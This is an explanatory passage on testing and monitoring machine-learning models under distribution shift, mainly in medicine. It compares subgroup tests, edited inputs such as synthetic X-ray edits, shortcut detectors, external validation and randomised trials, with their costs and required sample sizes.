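Input monitoring can also raise false alarms. If a diagnostic model errs on 5% of mild cases and 30% of severe ones, an influx of mild cases changes the inputs but makes the model more accurate. An engineer who assumes covariate shift can estimate the new accuracy by reweighting the old labelled cases to match the new inputs, but cannot confirm that assumption from the inputs alone. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) concludes that estimating a model's loss of accuracy from unlabelled data requires assumptions about the shift.

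In *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, Sanderink (2026) compared monitoring with and without outcomes for a model that ranks up to 100 American shares. Pooled estimates of the model's error on each share, computed from the inputs, hardly separated its good days from its bad ones (an AUC of about 0.55). An index of how well its earlier rankings had turned out reached an AUC of 0.72. This evidence comes from historical simulations, and the better detector did not improve the strategy's risk-adjusted return. The full system, which stopped trading when the index was low, had a Sharpe ratio of 1.88, against 2.73 for trading all the time.

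Collecting outcomes also takes time and money. A hospital that wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in a model's accuracy from 90% to 85%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, needs about 250 labelled cases. It needs about 5,700 to detect a fall to 89%. If the outcome is ten-year survival, it also has to wait ten years. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes quicker substitutes, such as readmission within 30 days in place of an outcome at 90 days. A substitute works only while its relationship with the real outcome holds, and it can be poor from the start, as billing codes were for sepsis.

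### What each test can reveal

Before deployment, engineers can choose from several tests, which differ in the changes they can reveal and in what they cost.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup tests | Effects of a new mix of recorded groups | Changes within groups, and groups nobody recorded | Enough labelled cases in every group |
| Edited inputs | Dependence on a feature that somebody thought to edit | Whether that feature's link with the outcome will change | A reliable way to edit, and experts to check it |
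| External validation | The combined effect of all differences at another site, including changes in P(Y\|X) | Later changes, and differences at other sites | Labelled outcomes from each site |
| Randomised trial | The effect of acting on the predictions | Effects under conditions unlike those of the trial | Many patients, time and possible harm |

Subgroup tests take the least effort, because they can reuse the ordinary test data. If only the mix of groups changes, an engineer can predict the new error rate from the error rate in each group. But small groups give imprecise results. D'Amour and colleagues compared ten copies of a network that classifies skin conditions, and one skin type had only 109 test images, so an accuracy of about 70% is uncertain by about 9 percentage points in either direction. Search methods such as OODSelect can look for groups that nobody has named, but they need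 labelled cases from the new environment.

An engineer can also change one feature of an input and see whether the prediction changes. D'Amour and colleagues did this with 15 networks that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records and had similar scores on ordinary held-out records. They moved each patient's records to a different time of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. The networks' scores fell and varied more from one network to another. Two networks that differed only in random seed changed their decisions mostly at different points in the records. In a preliminary check, a network trained without the time of day scored just as well on ordinary records, so their dependence on hospital routine seems to have been avoidable.

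Images are harder to edit than records. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that takes a real chest X-ray and a written instruction, and adds a disease while leaving the rest of the patient's anatomy largely unchanged. A radiologist and a radiologist in training judged 93% of the edited images realistic. For six conditions, they found the requested disease in 89% to 99% of the images. The researchers then added diseases to X-rays with no abnormal findings and tested four existing models on them. In every model, adding one disease changed the predictions for others. For example, adding a lung mass raised one model's predictions for all the other conditions by 20 to 58 percentiles.

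Some of these rises may have been correct. When the researchers used the image editor to add pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs), an enlarged heart also appeared in 92% of the edited images, because heart trouble often causes the fluid. A model that then predicts an enlarged heart is not using a shortcut. These extra changes cannot easily explain why adding oedema also changed the predictions for hernia, since the edited images seldom contained medically unrelated conditions. But an image editor trained on ordinary X-rays can learn the same correlations as the models it is supposed to check, which is a weakness of the test.

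Cooke and colleagues also used the edited images for training. On PadChest, an outside dataset, this raised the AUC for hernia from 0.78 to 0.90 and for pneumonia from 0.66 to 0.68, compared with a model trained on the same real images alone. The AUC for lung masses fell slightly. A model trained on much more data still did far better on pneumonia, at 0.88. Training on the edited images also made the model tend to underpredict a disease when another was present, because each edited image had only one added disease.

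Edits can reveal that a model depends on a feature, but someone still has to judge whether the feature will stay linked to the outcome. A model that uses an enlarged heart as evidence of oedema may be unreliable for identifying oedema specifically, yet it could predict well at every hospital where the two conditions occur together.

Engineers can also look for shortcuts inside a network. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods for detecting whether a network's internal representation of an X-ray contains information about the patient's sex, age or race. Three of the methods gave a positive result every time on artificial data with no shortcut. The artificial tests used 12 of the methods, and requiring at least seven to agree removed the false alarms. Even when a positive result is correct, the network may not use the information to make a diagnosis.

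External validation uses outcomes, so it can reveal changes in P(Y|X) that input monitoring would miss, but it does not separate the reasons for a drop in performance. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) considers a model that outlines brain lesions and does worse at a new hospital, where the scanners, the radiologists' labelling habits or the patients may differ. The paper estimates how much each mechanism contributed to the drop, which requires a causal model of how the images and labels arise.

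Success at one hospital is also weak evidence of success at the next. The X-ray network, for example, transferred from the NIH to Indiana but not to Mount Sinai. If a model passes at ten randomly chosen hospitals, it could still fail at up to 26% of all hospitals, at 95% confidence. It would have to pass at 59 in a row to lower that limit to 5%. Both limits apply only to hospitals like those in the sample, under the conditions at the time of the test.

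Only a randomised trial directly measures what happens when doctors act on a model's predictions. In the radiotherapy example, a trial would have found the 20 extra deaths per 200 patients, even though the model's AUC rose. Detecting smaller effects requires a large trial. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 10% to 9%, at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about 13,500 patients in each group. A trial that randomises doctors instead of patients needs more, because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes. With 50 patients per doctor and a correlation of 0.02 between their outcomes, the required number roughly doubles (1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98).

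A trial can also harm people. The pneumonia model treated asthma as protective, and a trial would have revealed the danger only after asthmatic patients had gone home and become seriously ill or died. The researchers found the error by reading the model's rules, which put no patient at risk. It therefore makes sense to fix the errors that safer tests can find before running a trial. A trial's result may also not last, because a model that helps under today's treatments may stop helping when they change.
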